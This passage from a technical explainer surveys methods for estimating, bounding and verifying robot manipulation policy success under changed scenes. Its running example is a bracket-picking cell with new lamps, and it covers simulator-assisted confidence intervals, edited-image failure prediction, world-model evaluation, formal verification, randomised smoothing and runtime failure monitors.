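3. The program computes a stake against every candidate rate $\mu$.
4. The robot performs the rollout, and only this real result changes the gambler's wealth.
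5. The program raises the trust in simulators whose predictions fitted the result and lowers it for the others. It also removes every $\mu$ against which the wealth has reached 20, and then returns to step 2.

The stake in step 3 is

$$\lambda_t(\mu)=\kappa\,\frac{m_t-\mu}{v_t+(m_t-\mu)^2}$$

where $\kappa$, at most 1, sets how aggressively the gambler bets. The program also caps the stake so that one unlucky result cannot reduce the wealth to zero.

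Suppose the true success rate is 0.68 and the gambler is betting against 0.60, with $\kappa=1$. If the simulators correctly predict 0.68, the stake is 0.36. A success then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.14 and a failure by 0.79, so the wealth grows in the long run and the program eventually rules out 0.60. If the simulators wrongly predict 0.50, the gambler bets on failure. A success then multiplies the wealth by 0.85 and a failure by 1.23, so the wealth tends to shrink and 0.60 stays in the interval longer.

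If the true rate is 0.60, neither stake makes money on average, so the chance of wrongly excluding 0.60 is still at most 5%, as in the ordinary betting test. A bad simulator therefore widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The owner can also include many simulators, because the penalty for having to find the best among $K$ of them grows only with $\log K$.

Chen and Weng report certificates 51.6% narrower on average than those of nine baselines. With at most 30 real results the reduction was 32.3%, and with at most ten it was 10%. The worst collection of simulators, which was biased, still narrowed intervals by 22.9% on average, but the spread was 60 percentage points, so it probably widened some of them. The owner of the bracket cell should not expect to halve a Clopper–Pearson interval, because the baselines include general inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which is looser than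 Clopper–Pearson for plain success counts.

The tests also provide little evidence about simulating a scene. One measured how accurately a humanoid robot followed joystick commands, others replayed recorded results from a mobile arm and a four-legged robot, and none changed how a scene looked. For the replayed results, the researchers had no matching simulator and instead used a collection of artificial probability distributions, which still narrowed the intervals. When each trial is scored only as success or failure, the mean determines the variance, so a collection of simulators amounts to a list of guesses at the success rate.

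This method has no correction from the old lamps that could mislead the owner under the new ones. The owner may use results from the old lamps to set the first stakes, because those results are known in advance. But the wealth must restart at 1, and all the evidence must come from real rollouts under the new lamps.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Editing photographs takes much less work than building a full simulator. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a program that uses edited photographs to red-team manipulation policies, which means deliberately searching for their weaknesses. RoboART predicts a policy's success in a changed scene without moving the robot there.

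RoboART starts with photographs from the beginning of ordinary rollouts. An image generator makes four edited versions of each, following a written instruction such as "change the background to red". A vision-language model then compares the versions with the original and chooses the one that best matches the instruction. If none of them matches, RoboART discards the photograph.

The policy's network then processes the edited image. Inside the network, an image becomes an embedding, a list of numbers from which the policy computes its action. RoboART measures how far this embedding lies from those of familiar images. Let $\phi(o)$ be the embedding of image $o$, and let $o_1,\dots,o_k$ be its $k$ closest familiar images. The distance is

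$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right)$$

The last step converts distances into a predicted success rate. If the policy succeeds in 65% of nominal rollouts, RoboART sets the distance threshold so that about 35% of nominal images exceed it. The predicted success rate for a changed scene is the share of its edited images that stay below the same threshold. If 80% of the images with blue light exceed it, the prediction is 20%. A similar detector can raise an alarm while the robot is working, but RoboART uses it here only to predict success rates.

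Majumdar and colleagues compared RoboART's forecasts with more than 500 real trials of two policies that grasp objects on a table. The twelve changed conditions were red, green and blue light, three table colours, four large or distracting objects, a person standing near the table and a different table height. The average difference between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The predicted ranking of the conditions also matched the measured ranking fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

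Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut a policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table change would lower the success rate far more. However, a different table height changes how high the arm has to reach as well as how the scene looks.

### An average error is not a bound

When the average error over twelve conditions is 0.10, individual predictions can be off by much more. Nine could be exact and three wrong by 40 percentage points. If RoboART predicts 90% success under the new lamps in the bracket cell, a true rate of 50% would still be consistent with the published average. That average also comes from two particular policies in twelve chosen conditions. It may not apply to the owner's policy and lamps, because nobody drew them at random from a larger collection that includes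 the tested ones.

The measured success rates are uncertain too, because each comes from only about 20 trials. For a true rate near 50%, sampling alone produces an average error of about 0.09, so the 0.10 could be mostly noise. Majumdar and colleagues describe 0.19 as roughly within the range of noise as well, but that would be a large error even for a single condition, and the average over twelve conditions is unlikely to be that high by chance.

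RoboART's one statistical guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which sets the threshold to limit how often new nominal images exceed it. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the robot fails in a changed scene. To predict that, RoboART also assumes that unfamiliar images and failures occur at about the same rate. Like SureSim's correction, the threshold comes from nominal conditions and may not suit others. For example, a policy might handle a blue tray well even though images of the tray exceed the threshold.

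Edited images are also a weak substitute for real ones when the lamps are new. Majumdar and colleagues point out that their lighting edits leave the objects' shadows unchanged, and that edits to the overhead and wrist images need not agree with each other. The owner could instead install the new lamps and photograph brackets with the real cameras. But when the researchers ran their detector on real images from the changed scenes, the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21. These errors suggest that realistic shadows alone would not make the forecasts accurate. They don't show that edited images are better, because the researchers had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

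The forecasts were more useful for deciding where to collect new demonstrations. The researchers recorded about an hour of data in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions (blue light, the changed table height and a blue table) and trained one policy further on that data. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. Under the other colours of light and table, it rose by a factor of two to five, even though the new data included none of those colours.

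### Rebuilding the cell from photographs

Researchers can reconstruct a workplace from photographs instead of modelling it by hand. Many recent systems use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the photographs and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. A physics simulator moves the robot arm and the objects in front of this background.

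*PolaRiS* (2025) builds such scenes from a video scan to test policies trained on real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a clearly higher correlation with real success rates than PolaRiS, on scenes the SimFoundry researchers rebuilt themselves with both systems. *ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) needs only one photograph. Its researchers tested the geometry by replaying recorded arm movements in five reconstructed scenes. The simulated gripper moved the right object to its target in all five, compared with two for an older single-photo method. A generative model fills in the background that the photograph doesn't show.

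Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, tested whether a reconstruction can be used to identify the better of two policies. They filmed three workplaces for about four minutes each and compared two versions of π0.5 on three tasks in every workplace, with 20 real and 80 simulated rollouts per policy. In eight of the nine comparisons, the same policy did better in simulation and in the real trials. If the nine comparisons were independent, the 95% lower bound on the rate of correct choices would be 57%. With 20 real rollouts per policy, the worse policy can also come out ahead in the real trials.

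To avoid unrealistic slipping in the physics engine, the researchers attached a simulated object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touched it. A policy that grips a bracket too loosely would therefore look better in this simulation than in the press. Nishizawa and colleagues claim only that the ranking carries over, not the success rates, and say they have found no generally reliable rule for accepting or rejecting a reconstructed scene.

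A reconstruction made under the old lamps also contains their light, because the blobs have the colours that the camera recorded, including shadows on the wall and highlights on the press. The owner can rescan the cell under the new lamps in a few minutes of filming. The brackets are harder to update, because the simulator usually draws movable objects as separate models with its own lighting, so a new scan does not automatically reproduce the new glare on the steel. Even if the new scan looks perfect, the owner does not know whether the simulated ranking still matches the real one, because the two were compared under the old lamps.

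### Video models as test beds

A video world model uses the current camera images and the arm's next planned movements, rather than a 3D scene, to generate the images the cameras would record. The policy computes its next movements from these images, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. To test a changed scene, the team edited the first overhead image, generated matching views for the other three cameras and ran the policy for eight seconds of generated video. People then judged whether the attempt succeeded. The team also recreated the edited scenes with real objects, and its comparisons used more than 1,600 real trials in total.

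The changes were a coloured cloth as background, small or large soft toys as distractors, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The team also reports a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. With real success rates $R_i$ for $n$ policies or conditions, this measure is

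$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulation puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Mixing up two conditions with almost equal success rates therefore costs little. The result is encouraging for changes of background, but it covers only a handful of conditions, and lighting was not among them.

Both measures can give a perfect score even when every predicted success rate is wrong. If three policies have real success rates of 40%, 60% and 80% and the model predicts 10%, 30% and 50%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. A developer could still use these predictions to pick the best policy, but an owner who needs an 80% success rate would wrongly reject the third policy. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure closer to what the owner needs to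 know, the probability that the real success rate exceeds a required value given the simulated rate, but leaves its calculation to future experiments.

The success rates from Veo were lower than the real ones, but other video models err in the opposite direction. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models compared made the tasks easier than they were on the robot, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that its baseline models often overestimated success. One reason is that a model may generate a successful grasp when the real gripper would have missed, an error that also distorted some predictions in *PlayWorld* (2026). A generated rollout should end in the same success or failure as the real one would have, a property Wan and colleagues call "outcome preservation."

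Papers on newer models report closer agreement. PlayWorld's predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.88. *ProWorld* (2026), which also predicts the robot's own readings and trains on failed actions, reached 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. Small samples limit some of these comparisons. *Persistent Robot World Models* used only five real rollouts per task and policy, so one attempt could shift a success rate by 20 percentage points. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but help to rank policies.

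An owner can use a video model's bias under the old lamps to correct its predictions under the new ones only if the bias stays the same when the scene changes. A constant bias across the changes in the Veo study would have given a correlation of 1, apart from sampling noise, but the correlation was 0.86. *GeniWorld* (2026) reports that its model's agreement with real results stays consistent when the environment changes, which would make such a correction more plausible. However, that finding covers only its own model, robot and four tasks.

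Badithela and colleagues suggest that video models could eventually replace the physics simulator in evaluations like theirs. The owner of the bracket cell would then not have to model the steel and lamps, because the video model could start from photographs taken under the new lamps. The owner would still need real rollouts under those lamps to measure the correction.

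## Can a guarantee cover scenes that were never tested?

A guarantee for untested scenes needs an assumption that links those scenes to something known. Statistical methods assume that the new scenes are rare or that they resemble the tested ones. Formal proofs assume that a mathematical description covers every image the camera will record. Either assumption can be reasonable for small changes, but both are hard to justify for new lamps.

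### When only a few scenes are new

The ice-pouring policy of Vincent and colleagues had a lower bound of 0.641 on its success rate with objects of other colours on the table. Suppose at least 95% of future scenes come from that same distribution and nobody knows anything about the rest. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible share of unknown scenes, the future success rate is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\underline{p}=0.95\times 0.641\approx 0.609$$

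even if the policy fails in every unknown scene. The bound keeps its 95% confidence as long as the assumption about $\varepsilon$ is true.

In the bracket cell, this works for rare events such as a visitor's shadow or a single tray in an odd colour. After the owner replaces the lamps, every scene is new, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound drops to zero.

### Measuring how different the new scenes are

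Another approach measures the difference between the tested scenes, with distribution $D_0$, and the future ones, with distribution $D_1$. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(D_0,D_1)=\sup_A\,|D_0(A)-D_1(A)|$$

If the policy's chance of success in any particular scene stays the same, its success rate can fall by at most this distance:

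$$p_1\ge p_0-\mathrm{TV}(D_0,D_1)$$

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves the general version, in which the average of any bounded quantity changes by at most its range times the distance. At a distance of 0.05, the bound falls from 0.641 to 0.591. This is lower than 0.609 because the policy might have succeeded in all the scenes that disappeared.

If someone paints the wall behind the press green, the probability of the event "the wall is green" rises from 0 in the tests to 1, so the distance is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The same happens whenever old and new images can be told apart perfectly. Imperfect separation can also make the bound useless. Given equal numbers of old and new images, the best possible classifier is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. If any classifier is right more than about 82% of the time, the distance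 exceeds 0.641 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The distance counts every visible difference, even in a wall that the policy may ignore. Comparing actions instead of images avoids this. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds what happens when one policy replaces another. If their action distributions differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, the chance that the two rollouts have diverged grows by at most $\delta$ per step. The same argument covers new lamps, because they change which actions the network chooses in a given physical state. Over the 300 steps of a bracket pick, a $\delta$ of 0.001 could lower the success rate by 0.3, and a $\delta$ of just over 0.002 could lower it by the full 0.641. The bound is useless for a deterministic policy, because it treats movements of 10.0 and 10.1 millimetres as entirely different actions, at distance 1.

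Total variation is more useful when a change is small by design. *PACT* (2026), for example, uses it to limit how much each step of safety training can change a diffusion policy for manipulation.

### The worst distribution in a chosen set

A distributionally robust bound is the lowest success rate over a set of possible future distributions, such as all those within a chosen distance of the tested one. The distance is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of up to 0.02 lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, and 0.641 becomes 0.541. However, if the new scenes contain anything that was impossible in the old ones, such as the green wall, their divergence from the old ones is infinite, and no set with a finite limit on KL divergence includes them.

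A guarantee based on the Wasserstein distance can cover an untested scene, such as one with a green wall. The distance measures how much the tested images would have to change, pixel by pixel, to become the new ones. But the guarantee also needs a limit on how fast the success rate can fall as an image changes, and nobody has established such a limit for a large vision-language-action model (VLA).

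The main difficulty is choosing the size of the set. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues point out in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) that existing control methods of this kind require exact knowledge of the set. The owner would have to record scenes under the new lamps to learn how much they shift the images, and could just as well run the rollouts there instead.

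### Reweighting old trials

Conformal prediction gives a limit that the next measurement will respect with a chosen probability. Suppose the owner measures how far off-centre the bracket sits in the fixture after each of 59 rollouts. For 95% probability, the limit is the $k$-th smallest offset, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil=\lceil 0.95\times 60\rceil=57$$

If the next rollout comes from the same distribution, its offset is equally likely to take any of the 60 ranks, so the probability that it is at most the 57th smallest is 57/60, or 95%.

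When the future mix of scenes differs from the tested one, the owner can give each old rollout the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}$$

where $d_1(x)$ and $d_0(x)$ are the probabilities of scene $x$ in future use and in the test. Suppose half of the rollouts took place by day and half after dark, but 80% of future work will be at night. Night rollouts then get a weight of 1.6 and day rollouts 0.4. The limit is the smallest offset at which the weighted share reaches 95%, counting the next rollout as one more entry with an unlimited offset.

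This works only if the owner knows the weights, a given scene still leads to the same results, and every kind of future scene occurred in the test. New lamps violate the last condition, because $d_0(x)$ is then zero and the weight is undefined. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add that the owner usually has to estimate the weights, which can weaken the guarantee.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. If only 6 of 60 rollouts took place at night but 90% of future work will be at night, each night rollout gets a weight of 9 and each day rollout a weight of 1/9. The 60 weighted rollouts then provide about as much information as seven unweighted ones.

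Using a guarantee can even cause the shift that invalidates it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues studied controllers that keep a safety margin set by conformal prediction. Once the controller uses the margin, the robot visits different states from those in the calibration data. In one of their examples, the original controller is always safe, but the one with the calibrated margin can leave the safe region. Their solution limits how much each update may change the system's behaviour, which requires analysing how sensitive its movements are to the update.

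*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a related guarantee on VLAs. Its method lets the policy abstain from risky actions and aims to keep the violation rate of executed actions at or below 5%. Under four mild shifts, such as a subset of the objects or a different task suite, the median violation rate stayed below 4.5%. When a parameter went beyond its calibrated range, the rate rose to 8.7%. The researchers recommend calibrating over a somewhat wider range than the robot is expected to meet. In the bracket cell, that would mean including lamps brighter and dimmer than any the owner plans to install.

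### Treating whole factories as samples

A supplier that equips many factories could treat each one, with its own lamps, walls and trays, as a random draw. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds then apply to factories that nobody has tested. PAC-Bayes bounds have the added advantage that the supplier can train and certify on the same environments. Training has to produce a distribution $\rho$ over policies instead of a single policy, and the supplier must fix a starting distribution $\rho_0$ before seeing the environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a common form of the bound is

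$$R(\rho)\le\hat{R}(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)+\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average failure rate in the $N$ training environments and $R$ the rate in new ones. With a failure rate of 10%, a divergence of 5 and 95% confidence, 100 environments give a bound of 33% and 1,000 give 18%. Once the divergence reaches twice the number of environments, the bound exceeds 100%. Training a network with billions of parameters can easily move it that far from its starting distribution.

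A bound on the average can also hide a few factories where the policy hardly works. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the share of new environments in which a policy reaches a required level of performance. The method works for any trained policy and accounts for the uncertainty from sampling only some environments and running only some rollouts in each. In an illustrative grid world, 250 environments with 1,000 rollouts each gave a bound at 99% confidence. At half a minute per rollout, a single arm would need about 87 days to run that many, but 250 factories working in parallel with one arm each would need a little over eight hours.

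Both methods assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Their guarantees do not cover, for example, a type of lamp that came onto the market after the sampling.

Other 2026 certificates for learned control also do not cover new scenes. The noise tests by GS and colleagues use no camera images. *AURA* (2026), on memory for robot policies, reports values for a theoretical bound but describes them as diagnostics for the situations the policy visited. It says the certificate does not extend to distribution shifts at deployment.

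### Proving a bound for every input

A formal proof needs no assumption about how often each input occurs. The usual technique is bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. A small network, adapted from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, shows how it works. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, and two neurons that replace negative values with zero:

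$$z=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$

Suppose $z$ is the speed of a gripper in centimetres per second, and the task is to prove that it never exceeds 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation tracks an interval for each value. Each sum lies between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, and $z$ lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because it treats the two sums as independent. They can't both reach 2, since $x_2$ would have to be 1 in one and −1 in the other.

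A tighter method keeps track of the inputs. For $y$ between −2 and 2, the curve $\max(0,y)$ never rises above the straight line $y/2+1$. Using this line for both neurons gives

$$z\le\frac{(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)}{2}+2=x_1+2\le 3$$

Now $x_2$ cancels out, but 3 is still above the limit.

The verifier then splits the problem according to which neurons are active. If both are, $z$ equals $2x_1$. If only one is, $z$ equals $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$, and if neither is, $z$ is zero. In all four cases $z$ is at most 2, which completes the proof. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so verifiers try to settle as much as possible with the straight lines.

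The bounds loosen quickly as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics cards, which forced them to use simple intervals in parts of the network. Compared with the tighter method, this shifted the bounds by up to about 6 for a four-layer network and by almost 800 for a six-layer one.

A proof about a network may also fail to hold on the robot because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas a real computer rounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules for counterexamples that are valid only because of rounding, and notes that results very close to the limit can still change with the software that runs the network.

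### Adding noise to a photograph

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer the network gives most often. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) uses this method for questions about medical images, following a 2019 result by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $p_A$ the probability of the most frequent answer. Changing the image by a distance $r$, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the probability of that answer falls to

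$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so it cannot change within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

The radius of 0.58 covers very little of the change a lamp can cause in an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If they all rise by the same amount $b$, the image moves by $b\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\,b$. The radius therefore allows a uniform change of 0.0015, which is less than half of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Covering a change of 0.1 would take noise about 67 times as strong, which would hide the bracket.

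The method is also slow. The program can only estimate $p_A$, and 299 noisy copies would all have to give the same answer to show with 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. If each pass through the network takes 0.1 seconds, one decision takes about half a minute. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) confirms an earlier result that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples can be enough with minimal loss. It also extends smoothing to generative models, including VLAs, by sorting the output into a fixed set of answers, such as commands for a service robot. A certificate of this kind could show that the robot still chooses "pick up the bracket", but not that the gripper arrives at the right place.

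### Brightness and camera angle as inputs

The radius is so small because the guarantee has to hold for changes in all 150,528 directions, but a lamp does not change pixels in arbitrary ways. If the only change is a uniform shift in brightness, a single number $b$ describes it, and the program can add random noise to $b$ alone. The same formula then gives a radius of 0.58 in brightness, more than half of the full scale, if one ignores that pixels cannot go below black or above white. This figure also assumes that the policy gives the same answer in 99% of the brightened and darkened copies, which it may not.

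Bound propagation benefits in the same way. An extra layer in front of the network adds $b$ to every pixel of a photograph, and the verifier bounds the action for all $b$ between, say, −0.1 and 0.1. The verifier can split this range into many small pieces, which would be impossible with 150,528 separate inputs. The result covers uniform changes of up to 25 grey levels, but only for that photograph, so a bracket in another position needs a separate proof.

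Other physical changes are harder to express as a formula. When a camera turns in place, a formula can compute most of the new picture from the old one, but moving the camera sideways brings surfaces into view that the old picture doesn't show. Moving a lamp shifts shadows and puts highlights on the steel, and calculating these requires knowing the shape and finish of every object.

### Proofs over generated images

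A generative model can supply the missing formula by producing an image from the physical state. Katz and colleagues used this approach for a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, they trained a generator on flight simulator images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two extra numbers for everything else that varies between images.

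Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that maps four numbers to a steering command. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into a 128 by 128 grid and bounded the steering command in each cell. From these bounds, one can calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next and whether it could ever leave the runway.

The two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so they don't show which weather or light the proof covers. *Stochastic World Models* replaces them with measurable conditions, so the proof can establish, for instance, that a property holds for every lamp strength within a stated range. This is closer to what the owner of the bracket cell would want. The proof also allows the conditions to change at every step, which is stricter than necessary for fixed lamps and could make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe.

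Such a proof still applies to a real camera only if the generated images match the real ones closely enough. The new model scored 0.823 for structural similarity on unseen colour frames, compared with 0.489 for the older generator, where 1 means identical. But the frames came from a driving simulator, and the researchers state that there is no formal guarantee that their model matches the camera it replaces.

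Testing the match on real images would make part of the argument statistical again. Even a small rate of mismatches would add up over a rollout. If 99% of frames had a close enough match and the frames were independent, only about 9% of 238-frame rollouts would match throughout. Real frames in a sequence are not independent, so such a test should use the whole rollout as its unit.

### How far the proofs are from a VLA

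Some verifiers can handle fairly large networks if they only have to analyse one pass through them. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, was entered in a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Its entry doesn't show that it solved the benchmark, and OpenVLA is about 50 times as large as VGG-16. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a test network with over a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer.

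A proof about a robot has to cover many steps, because each action changes the next image. *Stochastic World Models* attempted such a proof for a car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. The car makes 20 decisions per second for 11.9 seconds, or 238 steps, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers divided all combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and tried to determine for each cell whether the car would brake in time.

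With greyscale images and an older image generator, they settled every cell, either proving it safe or finding a failure. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics card, about 880 of them on the last fifth of the cells. With colour images and the new model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498 in 550 hours, leaving 1,825 unresolved. Most of the failures are weak evidence of a flaw in the network, because by the benchmark's own braking constants, even full braking could not stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

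The colour result uses a small network to estimate the distance. The researchers also gave the verifier about ten hours with each of three such networks:

| Network that estimates distance | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

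The most accurate network is by far the hardest to verify. Attention, the core mechanism in VLAs, is part of the reason, since the small attention network yields fewer than half as many proofs as a convolutional network of similar size.

OpenVLA has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, and a typical input image has 49 times as many values. The number of steps is a smaller obstacle, because the 300 steps of a bracket pick are not many more than 238. The number of physical variables matters much more, since the car has only distance and speed, while the bracket cell has at least nine variables, including six joint angles and the bracket's position and rotation in the tray. Dividing each variable into 100 parts gives 10,000 grid cells for the car and 10¹⁸ for the bracket cell. A proof would also need equations for the gripper's contact with the bracket, and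 Wan and colleagues note that formal guarantees are only credible when such assumptions about the dynamics fit the task. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) weakens the guarantee to make verification easier, but is still limited to fairly low-resolution greyscale images.

CertVLA can handle larger networks than the other methods because it runs the policy on altered images instead of analysing the network. It uses a set of masks in which at least one completely covers any patch up to a fixed size. CertVLA blacks out one region, computes an action, and checks whether the action stays nearly the same when it also blacks out a second region. If the action stays nearly the same for every second mask, it cannot depend much on the patch, because one of those masks must have covered it. With 64 masks, a single decision can take more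 than 4,000 passes through the network, although CertVLA stops as soon as one first mask passes the test.

Lu and colleagues count a rollout as certified only if it succeeds and every decision in it passes. In simulation with printed patches, 94% of rollouts were certified with OpenVLA-OFT, 82.5% with a specially tuned OpenVLA, 76.5% with π0.5 and 61.75% with π0. On a real arm, a patch lowered π0.5's success from nine in ten rollouts to four in ten. The defence raised it to six in ten, including three in ten that were certified. Guaranteeing success in advance would also require assuming that consistent actions always complete the task.

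Larger masks would not extend the defence to new lamps, because a mask over the whole image would hide the bracket too.

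## Can the robot detect that a scene lies outside its tested conditions?

A certificate obtained under the old lamps does not cover the new ones, so the owner of the bracket cell may want a warning when the policy has trouble. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the policy's inputs or behaviour during operation and raises an alarm when they look unfamiliar. The simplest useful monitor is a timer that raises an alarm if the switch in the fixture has not registered a bracket after 15 seconds. The timer catches almost every failed cycle, but too late to prevent the failure, so a more complicated monitor is worth having only if it warns earlier.

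### What a monitor can measure

One approach is to compare each camera image with images from successful rollouts. Monitors often compare the policy's embeddings of these images, much as RoboART does offline to predict success rates. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present a monitor called FIPER that uses two extra networks for this. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ for embeddings $\phi(o)$ from successful rollouts. The score of a new image $o$ is the remaining gap:

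$$s(o)=\lVert f(\phi(o))-g(\phi(o))\rVert$$

The gap between $f$ and $g$ is small for images like those in training. It is usually larger for unfamiliar images, because $f$ was not trained to match $g$ on them.

A monitor can also use the policy's actions. A diffusion policy can generate many action sequences from the same image, and these may scatter when the policy has no clear way to continue. FIPER measures this scatter with entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight groups. Variance would be high even when the samples form two widely separated groups of good movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Sentinel, a 2024 monitor described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), compares successive plans where they overlap in time, and its score rises if they keep conflicting. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty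 for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to the policy's weights and measures how much the resulting actions differ.

A monitor can learn from past failures if they are available. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a small network that turns the internal features of a VLA into a failure score. The network trains on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, and nobody has to mark when a rollout went wrong.

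Sentinel's second part is a vision-language model that judges from images whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and raise an alarm only after the error is visible. Signals from inside the policy need much less computation, but Wan and colleagues caution that they measure the network and are only indirectly related to the task.

### How high to set the alarm

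Every such score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction can set one from successful rollouts alone, using the same ranking rule that gave the limit on bracket offsets. Suppose the owner records 99 successful rollouts under the old lamps and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 scores, since 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. The next successful rollout under the same conditions causes a false alarm only if its highest score is among the five highest of the 100, which has a probability of 5%. The owner uses one score per rollout because successive images within a rollout are too similar to count as separate samples. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also sets its thresholds from the highest score in each rollout, after smoothing the scores so that one odd image does not trigger an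 alarm.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 rollouts that the owner might have recorded. About one set in twenty gives a long-run rate above 9%. With $n$ rollouts, the lowest limit the owner can set on that rate is $1/(n+1)$, so with ten rollouts the limit cannot be below 9%.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A program that ignored the cameras and drew a random score for each rollout would satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of failures. Under the new lamps, even the limit on false alarms no longer holds, because the scores come from a different distribution. Every successful rollout might exceed the threshold, or glare might cause failures without changing the score.

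To put an upper limit on the share of failures the monitor misses, the owner needs examples of failures. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of them, it must catch 59 in a row. If the policy fails in 1% of rollouts, collecting 59 failures takes about 5,900 rollouts, and the result holds only for the conditions of those rollouts.

A constant threshold can also be insensitive, because the most erratic phase of the task determines its height. Many monitors therefore let the threshold vary over the rollout:

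$$\eta_t=\mu_t+h\,w_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score at time $t$, and $w_t$ describes how much scores typically vary at that time. Both are calculated from one part of the recorded rollouts. The number $h$ is the conformal threshold for the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/w_t$ in each rollout from the other part, so the limit on false alarms still applies to the rollout as a whole.

### How many failures the monitors catch, and how early

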